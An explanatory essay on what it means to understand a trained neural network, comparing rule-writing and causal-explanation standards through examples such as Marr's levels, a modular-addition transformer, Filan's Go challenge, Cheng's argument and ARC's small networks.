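# What it takes to understand an AI system that was trained rather than written: stating its rules or explaining its causes

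## What is specified and what is not when a network is trained

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. The output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have billions of weights and sometimes trillions. Developers set the weights through an automatic search called training, rather than by hand. The search runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to correct its output.

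The people who build such a system can therefore read every number inside it and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. Researchers disagree about how serious this is, partly because they mean different things by "understand". Some would claim to understand a network only once they could write down its rules, while others would be satisfied with knowing which parts cause which behaviour.

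### Written programs and trained networks

In an ordinary program, somebody decided each step. The programmer of an older chess program wrote one rule that gives a knight 3 points and a rook 5, another that puts captures first in the search, and a setting for how many moves ahead to look. When the program blunders, a programmer can look for the responsible line and change it. People expect someone to understand how other artefacts work, too. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott says he does not know exactly how a toaster oven works but assumes that someone does.

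The builder of a trained network makes different kinds of decisions. She chooses an architecture, which fixes the network's units and how they connect. She chooses an objective, which measures how wrong an output is. For a language model, the basic task is to predict the next word of a text. She also chooses the data from which the training examples come.

The search does the rest. The weights start at random values because, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, researchers have no idea how to choose good ones in advance. The network receives a snippet of text and produces a prediction. The training program compares the prediction with the word that actually came next, works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, each weight w changes by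 the rule

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the error and η (eta) is a small number that sets the size of the step. A language model goes through this trillions of times. Later rounds of training, which turn a predictor of text into a chatbot that follows instructions, use other examples and feedback from people, but they too work by adjusting weights.

The rule contains nothing about grammar, chess or arithmetic. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges describes the procedure, gradient descent, as a search algorithm, and says the builders know what problem they posed and that the computer found some solution, but have very little idea what the solution is. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives the same account of its own work in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025): "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge."

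A network trained only on games by a player who calculates two moves ahead may not learn to calculate two moves ahead itself. In a 2026 post, kripken, a blogger with a background in computer science and neuroscience, points out that the network could simply memorise those games. It would then look like a two-move calculator on the positions it had seen and play far worse on any others. Because the training examples specify outputs but not how the network should produce them, they also leave open what it will do on other inputs.

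People often sum this up by saying that networks are "grown, not made". Trott has used the comparison himself but has mixed feelings about it, because it conveys that the builders do not fully understand the network, but not what they do not understand. His plainer version is more useful: engineers know what they trained the model to do and how they trained it, but they do not always know why it also does other things, or how it does them.

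### Marr's three levels and a chess engine

Many researchers describe this gap using vocabulary from David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision. Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding a machine that processes information requires an account of it at three levels. The computational level concerns the task: what the machine computes, and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents its input and output, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical device that carries out those steps. Marr stressed that the levels constrain one another only loosely. Many algorithms can do the same task, and very different hardware can run the same algorithm, so a person may know the task and the hardware without knowing the algorithm.

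kripken works this out for a traditional chess engine, the kind that people wrote line by line. Its task is to choose, for any position, the move most likely to lead to a win. Its implementation is code in some programming language, running on an ordinary processor. In between there are several possibilities. The engine may hold a long list of memorised positions with their outcomes and pick the move that leads to the best one. Or it may calculate, trying out promising moves and replies and scoring the positions that result. (Real engines can do both, with memorised positions most useful at the start and end of a game.)

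The best way to beat a chess engine depends on how it chooses its moves. If it only looks positions up in a list, a player can make odd moves until the game reaches a position that is not on the list, after which the engine will blunder. Odd moves give no particular advantage against an engine that calculates three moves ahead. Against that engine, the player should prepare a threat that takes four moves to arrive, because the engine's calculation stops too early to find it. A player who knew only that the machine plays chess would have no way to choose between these plans, even with the machine running in front of her.

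Even the source code would help her mainly by letting her look up the search depth, which she could also estimate by giving the engine test positions. So working out a written program's algorithm takes work too. But someone chose the depth, and she can find that choice in the code.

The builder of a trained chess network knows the task because she set it, and the arithmetic because she programmed it. But she never told the network whether to memorise or calculate, or how far, and the answer isn't in the training code, so anyone who wants it has to investigate the finished network. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, maintain that people do know how networks work because people designed and built them. kripken grants that knowledge of the top and bottom levels is real and important, but objects that it doesn't extend to the middle level,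 where the engine's weaknesses are.

### A short recipe and a long result

The code that builders write is also much smaller than the network that training produces. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs. After training, the same network consists of millions of weights. Researchers have, in a sense, a complete description of it, since they can inspect any weight and recompute any step. Yet Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody could say how the network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing to the weights and the elementary operations.

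They traced the difficulty to compressibility, meaning whether a short description can replace a long one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to never lose. For Go, the board game at which computers had recently begun to beat world champions, nobody knows a compact way to judge a position. Players have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, largely without success, because any small set of rules leaves out much that a player still needs to learn.

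The number of possible games cannot be the whole reason, because Nim, in which players take counters from heaps, allows as many games as one likes if the heaps are big enough, and its winning rule still fits on one line. Lillicrap and Kording give a better reason, which is that the contents of the weights come from the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns tend to hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No principle generates these facts, so a network that performs as people do must learn them one by one and store a vast number of them. The recipe can stay short because it describes only how to absorb such facts and contains none of them. Attempts to shrink networks at the time supported this view. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were hard to shrink below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people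 could not make sense of even the shrunken versions.

Lillicrap and Kording concluded that researchers best understand a network through its recipe, meaning the architecture, the objective and the learning rule. Someone who has the recipe can build variants and predict roughly what a change will do, whereas someone who has only the finished weights can do little except run the network on the task it already performs. This was a conjecture about the state of the field, and they said it might fail. Researchers might yet find an intermediate language that describes trained networks compactly, or might prove that no such description exists.

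Some of what Lillicrap and Kording found missing in 2019 now exists. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have identified procedures by which language models do simple arithmetic or retrieve a relevant word from earlier in a sentence. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes networks trained with most connections forced to zero, in which small groups of parts are enough for certain simple behaviours. But the same paper opens with the admission that "we still understand very little about how they work".

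### Two questions and two standards

So far "understanding" has meant a person's understanding of a network. People also ask whether a network itself understands anything, such as whether a chess network understands chess or a language model understands arithmetic. That is a separate question from whether people understand the network. The programmer of a traditional chess engine may understand it thoroughly, but that doesn't settle whether the engine understands chess. A grandmaster understands chess, though no neuroscientist can explain in detail how her brain selects a move. Ignorance about a system is therefore no evidence that there is something deep in it. kripken objects to a similar inference, from "nobody knows how networks work" to "they could be conscious".

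The same experiment can bear on both how a network works and whether it understands, which may be why the two questions get mixed up. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses grokking, in which a network trains for a long time, seeming only to memorise its examples, and then rather abruptly begins to succeed on examples it has never seen. Measures of its internal complexity typically fall at the same time, as though a compact method had replaced the stored examples. This is a finding about how the network works, but the paper also treats it as an early sign that training can produce more than memorisation, and so as relevant to whether the network understands.

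Philosophers have a fairly developed view of what understanding adds to knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a person who can know that it is raining by opening her eyes, without any idea why it rains or when it will stop. On a common account, understanding consists in grasping how things depend on one another. A car mechanic with this grasp can make sense of an engine she has never seen and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. A student who only memorises facts from a textbook lacks it. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, the philosopher Stephen Grimm's version of the idea comes down to an ability to answer questions about how things could have been different. Understanding therefore comes in degrees, since one person can answer more of these questions than another.

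Not all philosophers think this is a special state of mind. Emily Sullivan replies that ordinary knowledge already requires such abilities. To know that a traffic light is red, for example, a person must be someone who would have noticed if it had been green. There is wider agreement that feeling that you understand something is weak evidence that you do. Many people are confident that they know how pedals drive a bicycle but get it wrong when they try to explain it. Lillicrap and Kording's argument should therefore be treated with some care, because it relies partly on what practitioners feel they grasp. Their admission that they could not say how a network sorts cats from dogs carries more weight, because it concerns a failure to explain.

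This discussion uses two competing standards for claiming to understand a system. The first, symbolic enumeration, requires a person to write out the system's knowledge or procedure in explicit symbols, as a list of rules or a program. The three rules for tic-tac-toe would meet this standard. Under the second, causal explanation, a person understands a system when she can say which parts produce a behaviour and what would change if someone altered them. The mechanic meets this standard, whether or not she could write a manual.

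Each standard applies to both questions. A person who studies a chess network needs, under symbolic enumeration, a written procedure that picks the same moves as the network. Under causal explanation, she needs to find, say, the components that register a threat to the queen and predict how play will change when she disables them. The network itself understands chess by the first standard if it holds the principles of the game in some explicit form. It meets the second if it tracks how the features of a position depend on one another, so that its play changes in the right way when a bishop stands one square over.

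Describing understanding in terms of dependence and what-if questions fits causal explanation better, but it does not settle the matter, because some philosophers hold that understanding means grasping the logical relation between statements. The standard of stating a system's rules in symbols also needs a qualification before anyone can use it. A network's weights and the code that runs them already form a complete program in explicit symbols. If that does not count as writing down the rules, the standard must require something more of the symbols, such as brevity or meaning to a human reader.

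## Understanding as the ability to write the rules down

If a network's weights already form a complete symbolic program, anyone who defines understanding as the ability to write the rules down has to say what kind of writing counts. There are roughly three kinds. The easiest to produce is a table that pairs every possible input with the system's output. Making one takes no insight, since its author only has to run the system on each input and record the result. A list of rules is shorter, because each rule covers many inputs ("if an enemy piece attacks the queen, move her"), and a person can read any single rule and see its point. The hardest to produce is a compact program, written by hand rather than trained, that does the same job as the system.

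Nobody could make the table for most interesting systems. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word prompts. But complete tables exist for a few small domains, and they help show how useful a complete description is.

### What the owner of a complete table knows

The largest tables of this kind cover the endings of chess games. An endgame table lists every position with only a few pieces left on the board and records whether the side to move wins, draws or loses with best play. The tables now cover positions with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion in all.

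The program that builds such a table works backwards from all the checkmates. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats this until it can't mark any more positions, and those left unmarked are draws.

Whoever owns the file can play these endings perfectly but may understand very little about them. Some of the forced wins run to more than 500 moves, and strong players who step through them cannot say what most of the moves are for. The owner can also use the table to answer what-if questions, such as what would happen if the bishop were one square over, but each answer takes a separate lookup, and nothing learned from one entry helps with the next.

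The ending of king and pawn against king shows what she is missing. Its table has just under 200,000 entries, yet chess books teach the ending in a few pages. In one rule, the player imagines a square with the pawn's path to the last rank as one side. If the defending king cannot step into that square on its next move, it will not catch the pawn. A player who knows this can judge many positions she has never seen and explain why they are lost. Symbolic enumeration must therefore require compactness as well as completeness. Otherwise, the owner of the seven-piece table would count as understanding seven-piece endings.

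A short text is not enough either. The program that works backwards from checkmate is short, and a student could write a version of it for the smaller endings. It generates the whole table, so in a sense it is a complete account of perfect play. Yet its author can learn almost nothing about a particular ending from it without running it on a computer. The program reflects more understanding than the table only if a person can also follow how it gets from a position to an answer.

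### A network that learned to add

Both the table and the compact program exist for at least one trained network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. This means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, much as a clock counts hours modulo 12, so that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

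Each number can take 113 values, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and a complete table of their sums has that many entries. Training used about 30 per cent of the pairs, and the network eventually got nearly all the others right. The network has more than 200,000 weights, so as a description of its own behaviour it is much longer than the table.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what those weights do. The algorithm places each number n on a circle at an angle of 2πkn/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. A full turn doesn't change a position on the circle, just as adding 113 doesn't change the remainder.

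The network first looks up the sines and cosines of the angles for the two inputs, a and b. It then combines them into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Finally, it gives every candidate answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

When p is prime, as 113 is, the cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only if a + b − c is a multiple of p, which happens only when c is the correct remainder.

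The case p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1 is small enough to check by hand. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1, and its score is cos(2π × 7/7) = 1. The score for c = 0 is cos(2π × 8/7), or about 0.62, and you can calculate the other candidates' scores the same way.

| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

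The right answer scores well above the others here because seven points on a circle lie far apart. With 113 points and k = 1, the answers on either side of the right one score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, so the margin is only 0.0015. Choosing another frequency does not widen the margin because 113 is prime, so each frequency arranges all 113 numbers around the same circle in a different order, and some wrong answer is always next to the right one. At k = 14, for example, the answers that are off by 8 are next to it, since 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of a full turn.

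Combining several frequencies solves the problem because each gives high scores to different wrong answers. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14, but −0.99 at k = 35. Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

This matters because the network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. To make the right answer a hundred times as likely as the next most likely answer, a network with one frequency would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000, while a network with these five would need a factor of only about 2. Training also penalised large weights, which is a plausible reason the network ended up with several frequencies.

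The trigonometric algorithm fits into a few lines of code, and a person can follow every step. An even shorter program for the same task adds a and b, divides by 113 and keeps the remainder. It reproduces all 12,769 entries, and any programmer could have written it before Nanda and colleagues trained the network. In Marr's terms, it describes the task but not the network's algorithm. So anyone who claims to understand this network needs a program that matches its steps as well as its answers.

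The difference becomes clear when the network is damaged. The trigonometric program implies that if damage left the network with only frequency 14, it would tend to confuse answers that are 8 apart. Nobody could predict that from the one-line program or the table.

### Soares's two tests

The strongest advocates of the compact program tend to be people who worry about what much more capable AI systems will do. One is Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (posted as So8res, 2023), he imagined a world that had halted AI progress and had to decide who might continue, and on what evidence. He wanted researchers to understand existing systems well enough to "reverse out the pertinent algorithms and data-structures" before continuing.

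Soares named two ways to demonstrate this. Researchers could write by hand "small programs that do parts of what AI can do with training", provided nobody had previously known how to code them. Or they could identify strange exploits and edge cases in advance rather than by trial and error.

Outsiders can check both demonstrations, which was important to Soares's argument. He feared that many teams would make reassuring claims about their own systems, and that officials would be unable to tell the real solutions from the false ones. An official does not need to understand a theory to see that a program works without training, or that a predicted failure occurs. He also wanted several teams with these abilities to hold competing theories of how the systems would behave at larger scale, so that a scientific consensus could form.

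Without the proviso that nobody could write the program before, a researcher could pass the test with the one-line adder and never look inside the network. Addition modulo 113 does not satisfy the proviso, since people already knew how to add. According to a paraphrase of Soares's views, posted under the essay by someone who had talked with him, the researchers would have learned a new algorithm from the network if nobody had ever thought of this way of adding.

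According to the same paraphrase, Soares thinks people understand some things about networks, but only as people might understand a computer when seeing its binary code for the first time, unaware that there is source code behind it. They might discover how the machine caches memory and recognise recurring patterns in how it stores data. Those discoveries would be true and useful, but these people would still know far less than someone who had read and understood the source code. On this view, interpretability researchers have made discoveries like these but still lack an understanding comparable to that of someone who has read and understood the source code.

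The comparison shows how someone can know many true things about a program and still miss its organisation. It also assumes a human-written source, which binary code normally has and a trained network does not. Whether training nonetheless produces something as orderly as source code is disputed, and Soares did not expect that it would. He predicted that a close look inside language models would reveal "an incredible mess" of coincidences and hacks. In his account, researchers would get the hand-written program by untangling this mess, and it would probably work better than the original. He considered this a danger, because the knowledge that lets people direct a system also lets them build a more powerful one.

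### Davis's engineers

Zack Davis describes an even more demanding ideal in *What Even Is This Timeline* (2026), the opening of a commentary on Anthropic's document about the character it wants its Claude AI models to have. He writes that a serious plan for making AI safe would rest on a mechanistic understanding of intelligence and human values. Its engineers would know what every part of the human brain does and "know how to write code that accomplishes the same work in purer form".

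Soares asked for small programs that do parts of what a trained system does. Davis's engineers could write such programs for every part, and for the brain as well. Davis's word "purer" also shows that he wants the engineers to keep the useful work and leave out whatever is there by accident, rather than transcribe everything.

Davis doesn't expect anyone to meet this standard soon. He calls the plan completely intractable and says it looked that way fifteen years earlier too. Since then, building very capable AI has stopped looking intractable, but the understanding he would have expected to come first is still missing. Developers now describe a character in ordinary English and hope training will make the model fit it. Davis uses his imagined engineers to show how far this falls short of the standard.

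A commenter on Soares's essay questioned the link between safety and this kind of knowledge. To build a network that behaves well in new situations, developers need to know which architecture and training will produce certain broad properties, whereas rewriting the network as a compact program requires knowing its algorithms in detail. Being confident of the broad properties may require knowing the detail too, but the commenter thought it much too early to conclude that. This is a fair objection to treating the compact program as a condition for safety, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that a person who can write the program understands something that other people do not.

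### The challenge to know what a Go program knows

In *Challenge*, AI safety researcher Daniel Filan (2021) turned the standard into a concrete project by inviting people to "know everything that the best go bot knows about go". The best publicly available program at the time was KataGo. Contestants could also build their own, more understandable program, but only if it was as good as the best. Go programs plan ahead, so contestants would have to understand planning as well as the detection of visual patterns. They would also have to update their understanding as the programs improved.

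Filan wrote that a successful contestant could say how the program would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as copying its moves, without trying it out. She could also write a new program that "plays go just like that go bot, without copying over all the numbers". Soares named two similar demonstrations two years later. Filan shared Soares's worry about success, and asked anyone who learned from the exercise how to build highly capable AI without deep learning to keep it to themselves.

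The Go program KataGo shows how hard it is to predict a trained system's failures by understanding it. By 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues had found a strategy that beat KataGo in the great majority of games, by slowly surrounding a ring-shaped group of stones whose danger it failed to recognise. Human amateurs could learn the strategy, but the researchers found it by trial and error, training a second network to play against KataGo, and nobody had previously identified the weakness by examining KataGo's weights.

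Commenter Donald Hobson raised a problem with the requirement to play "just like" the original. He imagined a second team that trains a similar program with a different random starting point and slightly different settings. The new program would be about as strong but would choose a different move in many positions. Some of a program's moves therefore depend on randomly generated numbers, and Hobson pointed out that people can only copy such numbers, not derive them from principles. Filan replied that he would accept an inexact description of the program's responses, as long as it captured all the relevant details.

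That suggests a weaker test, in which the contestant writes a conventional program, without training, that plays as well as the network but need not choose the same moves or reproduce its random details. Another commenter thought that even this was probably impossible. Much of the network's knowledge could be something like a weighted sum of 20,000 board features that happens to predict who will win, and there is no reason why the 20,000 weights should follow from anything shorter. A contestant could also pass the weaker test without understanding the network, because a program can match a network's performance by a quite different method, as the two ways of adding show. The contestant might understand Go extremely well and still be unable to say how KataGo chooses a move.

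### Whether "know" is clear enough to test

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that the challenge used the word "know" so broadly that it no longer had a clear meaning, and he encouraged Filan to restate the challenge without it. He said that on some readings the goal was unmanageable, like trying to convert an athlete's ingrained instincts into a set of propositions. If the propositions had to cover all the instincts, Ngo thought, Filan was in effect asking people to revive the old, hand-written style of AI.

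Filan accepted that the knowledge should cover the instincts, but allowed the propositions to take the form "it's a good idea to do x in case y". This makes the task less mysterious, but it also lowers the grade of understanding. A long enough collection of such statements is a list of rules. Hobson had already described how a person might understand in general how training produces useful rules, and inspect a few closely, but have far too many to consider them all. Filan doubted that trained networks just memorise rules in this way.

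They also disagreed about which object has the knowledge. Filan was inclined to say that the training program, which simulates games and determines the winner, contains the rules of Go and so knows them. Ngo compared the program to quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists. In his view, saying that quicksort "knows how" to sort lists adds nothing to saying that it sorts them. He was willing to say that the trained network knows a lot about Go, in roughly the way that a dog knows a lot about running.

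I think Ngo was right that the challenge as Filan stated it has no definite end point, but this is mainly a problem for the demand to know *everything*. The requirements to write a program and to predict responses hardly use the word "know", and people could test both without agreeing on a definition. Several participants suggested other ways to make the goal manageable. Nisan proposed a system that would correctly explain any move, position or principle on request, so nobody would have to hold all the knowledge at once. He also asked whether people could compress what the program knows into a one-year course for professional players. Such a course would omit a great deal, but it would have to consist of ideas that a person can learn and use.

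Filan said he would be surprised if the challenge took fewer than ten person-years, and granted that it would need a "massive heroic effort". He did not claim to have any special information suggesting that success was more likely than it looked.

### The laptop objection

It may be unfair to demand an understanding of neural networks that hardly anyone has of ordinary machines. In a separate exchange about a similar proposal, a critic with long training in computer science admitted to not understanding a laptop mechanistically. The critic would have been shocked to meet anyone who could trace how a laptop loads a web page down to the logic gates, the tiny switches that do the computing. Yet people designed laptops to be understandable and wrote good textbooks about them, advantages that neural networks lack.

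The defender of the proposal replied that nobody has to follow every gate. Understanding the intermediate parts and how they combine is enough, assuming that the gates below them work with a small error rate. No single person has to understand all the parts either. The companies that make laptops understand them well enough, even if each engineer knows only a portion.

This answers the objection for laptops. An engineer who works on a web browser can rely on a written description of what the processor does and leave it to someone else to explain how. Trott has the same confidence about his toaster. Symbolic enumeration should therefore apply to a group of people who divide up the parts, with no one expected to master the whole.

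The critic, however, was thinking of nineteenth-century scientists who are handed a laptop. They would have the complete machine but no description of its parts, and would first need to discover what the parts were. People who study a trained network are in a similar position, although they know the network's basic arithmetic and can repeat any experiment as often as they like.

The critic also roughly estimated that trying to understand an image classifier had cost 50,000 times as much as training one. Training cost about $50, while researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years on understanding one, or $2.5 million at $250,000 a year. The defender expected later attempts to be cheaper because researchers would have learned what to look for. The defender was also working on ways to make networks divide into modules that people could study separately. With such modules, the work might grow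 only in proportion to the size of the network. The critic expected it to grow faster, since even where a network does have separate parts, people may not be able to recognise them.

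## Whether trained networks contain a compact algorithm to be found

Asking for a hand-written program makes sense only if a program short enough to write exists. Engineers know that one exists for a laptop, because people designed and described the parts before anyone built the machine. For a trained network this is an assumption, and in 2026 a commenter disputed it at length under Davis's essay. The commenter complained that Davis had not absorbed the main lesson of deep learning, and argued that a better science of the mind would never have led to more legible AI, because capable systems have to be bulky.

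### Why an office program is so long

The commenter's main example is Microsoft Windows and Office, which together have roughly 400 million lines of code. The computer scientist Alan Kay has argued that programmers with better abstractions could do the same work with a small fraction of the code. The commenter believed this for years, but now thinks Kay misjudged what the software is for.

TeX, a typesetting program popular with mathematicians, produces book-quality pages with perhaps 15,000 to 150,000 lines of code. It can be that small because its users learn its rules and arrange their documents to suit them. Word's users hate learning rules and expect to be able to drop a spreadsheet into the middle of a letter or change the formatting anywhere. Supporting each of these freedoms takes more code. Better abstractions cannot remove this extra code, because it handles the variety of things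 people want to do.

A language model has to predict whatever people write, which is more varied still. The commenter therefore expects its weights to hold a huge library of facts, habits and special cases, tangled up with the logic that uses them, and thinks only the training procedure would have a clean, short description. Lillicrap and Kording reached much the same view through their balloon example. The commenter also compares the problem to physics, where the laws may be short but computing the world from them would also require its starting state, which is enormous.

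The commenter also points out that 400 million is roughly the number of weights in a small language model, and doubts that this is a coincidence. It probably is, though the analogy doesn't depend on the numbers matching. There is no fixed ratio between lines of code and weights, and the largest models have thousands of times more weights than that.

A second argument concerns the older, symbolic kind of AI, which applied rules to a description of a problem until it reached a solution. Even if those rules were perfect, a robot sent downstairs for a jug of milk would start with raw camera images, and no rules that a person could think up would turn those into a fridge, a door and a jug. People do this without effort, so some procedure for it exists. The commenter thinks it consists of a great many small regularities with no master algorithm underlying them.

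### Replies to the argument from bulk

One reader answered that researchers do sometimes extract clean mathematical structure from messy networks. For example, a language model may arrange the days of the week in a circle. The reader granted that the rest of such a model is still hard to make sense of, but held that the confusion comes from our description of the network. The commenter replied that stating a network's organising principle may take at least 500 million numbers, in which case the complexity belongs to the network itself.

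The commenter is right that some things have no short description. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none. But failing to shorten a particular object doesn't prove that it has no short description. The digits of π look random, yet a program of a few lines can print them. Mathematicians have also proved that no general method can find the shortest program for every string.

Even a short description of a trained network might not help people understand it, just as the short program that generates an endgame table does not explain the endings. The two sides therefore disagree about whether there is a short description that a person can follow.

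Another reader argued that the office program example counted against the commenter. Programmers could build Word only because it rests on simple recurring structures, such as parsers, which break text into its grammatical parts. The rest is clutter, but most of it matters only locally, so someone who knows the main structures can learn the details around one feature and change it more or less at will. This reader thought nobody could yet do the same with a language model, and would bet against anyone building the equivalent of GPT-3, a 2020 model, by hand.

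This reply is better because it accepts that trained networks are bulky but still allows that people could understand them. It also makes the dispute partly testable, since researchers can check whether a network reuses the same parts for different jobs.

*Reading Made-Up Minds* argues that trained networks do contain a compact algorithm that can be found. The essay grants that nobody can write a network's weights by hand, but argues that this doesn't make them impossible to understand, as critics have concluded. Compiled software also looks like meaningless numbers, yet engineers who have lost the source code can recover parts of it with a decompiler. In an experiment, the author gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." The models appeared to store the colour in one general-purpose slot, with a separate part selecting whether a question was about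 Anna's belief or about the world. The author could switch the answer from one to the other by altering only the selecting part. The models used the same arrangement for fictional and counterfactual statements, which is the kind of reuse a programmer would hope to find. This evidence is limited to one person's account of one behaviour.

### A proof that the valuable part has no rules

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, tries to settle the matter by logic. The argument uses expert systems, the leading form of AI in the 1980s, for which programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew as if-then rules. It has six steps:

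1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is functionally equivalent to an expert system.
4. History shows that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So no such set of rules covers everything the model can do.
6. This contradicts the supposition.

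Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities of language models and the unexplainable ones are the same.

The meaning of "expert system" changes between steps 3 and 4. In step 3, the term has to cover every possible set of readable rules, of any length, including those nobody has written. In step 4, it covers only the ones people have written. A set of rules that completely described a language model would, by definition, do whatever the model does. If that set counts as an expert system, at least one possible expert system is as strong as a language model, and step 4 is false. To defend step 4, Cheng would already have to know that no such rules exist.

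The conclusion also goes further than the premises. Even if no set of rules covers everything a model does, the six steps don't show that the valuable capabilities are in the part left over. That part might be worthless, such as the model's responses to strings of random characters.

Cheng attributes the supposed limit to a "representation mismatch". Human language and logic work with separate symbols, while a network works with continuous quantities that all influence one another, so describing a network in words is like copying an oil painting in mosaic tiles. But mathematics often describes continuous things with a few symbols, as the cosine formula does for the adding network. And language models run on digital computers, which store every weight as a finite string of bits. The remaining difficulty is the number of quantities that interact. Cheng partly concedes that the problem is length,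 much as it is for Word, when discussing Cook Ding, a butcher of legendary skill in an ancient Chinese text. Cheng writes that a thick enough manual could in theory list every branch of what he does, though nobody could produce it in practice.

Cheng also argues that AI systems could not supply the missing explanation, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a model from fully describing itself and a larger model would itself need explaining. But Gödel's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about arithmetic. It doesn't prevent a program from containing a complete description of itself, and programmers write programs that print their own source code as an exercise. A person can also check an explanation produced by a larger model without understanding that model.

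Even without a proof, forty years of failure to write the rules down is some evidence that they don't exist. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely success would have been if they did. The builders of expert systems relied on what specialists could tell them. If specialists cannot state much of what they know, interviews would have failed whether or not there were rules, so the failure is weak evidence. A failed attempt to extract rules from a trained network is stronger evidence, because researchers can inspect every weight and repeat any experiment. Cheng values such research for narrowing dangerous blind spots and building local causal understanding.

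### Networks small enough to explain completely

The fairest test of whether a trained network can be explained completely would be a very small network with a very simple task. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. In the family that ARC has studied longest, each network reads a sequence of numbers and gives the position of the second largest.

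ARC considers a network fully understood when researchers can deduce its accuracy from its weights, without simply running it on samples and without relying on too many coincidences. Each check on the weights that could as easily have gone the other way adds one bit of "surprise", and the total must not exceed the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and compares two numbers. ARC's researchers made 18 yes-or-no checks on it and found two pairs of values that agreed to about one part in 2,000. Counting one bit for each check and 11 bits for each pair, the total was 40 bits. From these findings they deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They thought 40 bits plausibly matched the amount of information that training had put into the network.

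The researchers reached their explanation by going through every case. Doing the same for a deeper network would not count as understanding it, because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth and the explanation would soon be longer than the weights. The requirement therefore rules out explanations that amount to a table of cases. For a network with 32 parameters that handles three numbers, the researchers shortened the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights, and they think they "more-or-less" understand it.

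The next network they worked on seriously has 432 parameters, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. They have not managed to explain it. They worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One, for example, keeps track of the largest number so far, and another does the same but leaves out one position. By extending this idea, they built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network are densely connected, and the researchers could not match them to anything in their own design. Two readers who took up the problem made some progress. One found that removing almost any neuron badly damaged the accuracy, so it seemed that few neurons could be ignored.

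This result doesn't fit well with either side's view. As with modular addition, a short program can do the task, but here nobody has found a similarly short method in the trained network. The argument from bulk doesn't explain the difficulty either, because this network has no facts about balloons or clowns to store. The obstacle seems to be that training rewards right answers but doesn't reward keeping the network's parts separate.

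Researchers have had more success with other small networks. In 2024 Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and colleagues built a method that automatically turns a trained network into a Python program. It tries to express the network's internal state in whole numbers, so that the network can be described as a list of states and transitions, and then searches for a short formula that reproduces the transitions. They tried it on 62 simple algorithmic tasks and got a correct program for 32. The 30 failures also matter, because short programs were likely to exist for all the tasks.

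Working out a small network's method can also expose its mistakes. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes how Quirke and Barez analysed a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers. The transformer failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry has to pass through several columns in a row.

### Training networks to be readable

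If ordinary training leaves the parts tangled, developers could train differently. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* measured how much it helps to force most connection weights to zero. The paper compared a sparse language model with an ordinary (dense) one that predicted text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, it reduced each model to the smallest group of parts that could still do the task, called a circuit. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average than the dense model's. Deleting a sparse circuit and leaving everything else in place severely damaged performance on the task, which showed that the circuit was also necessary.

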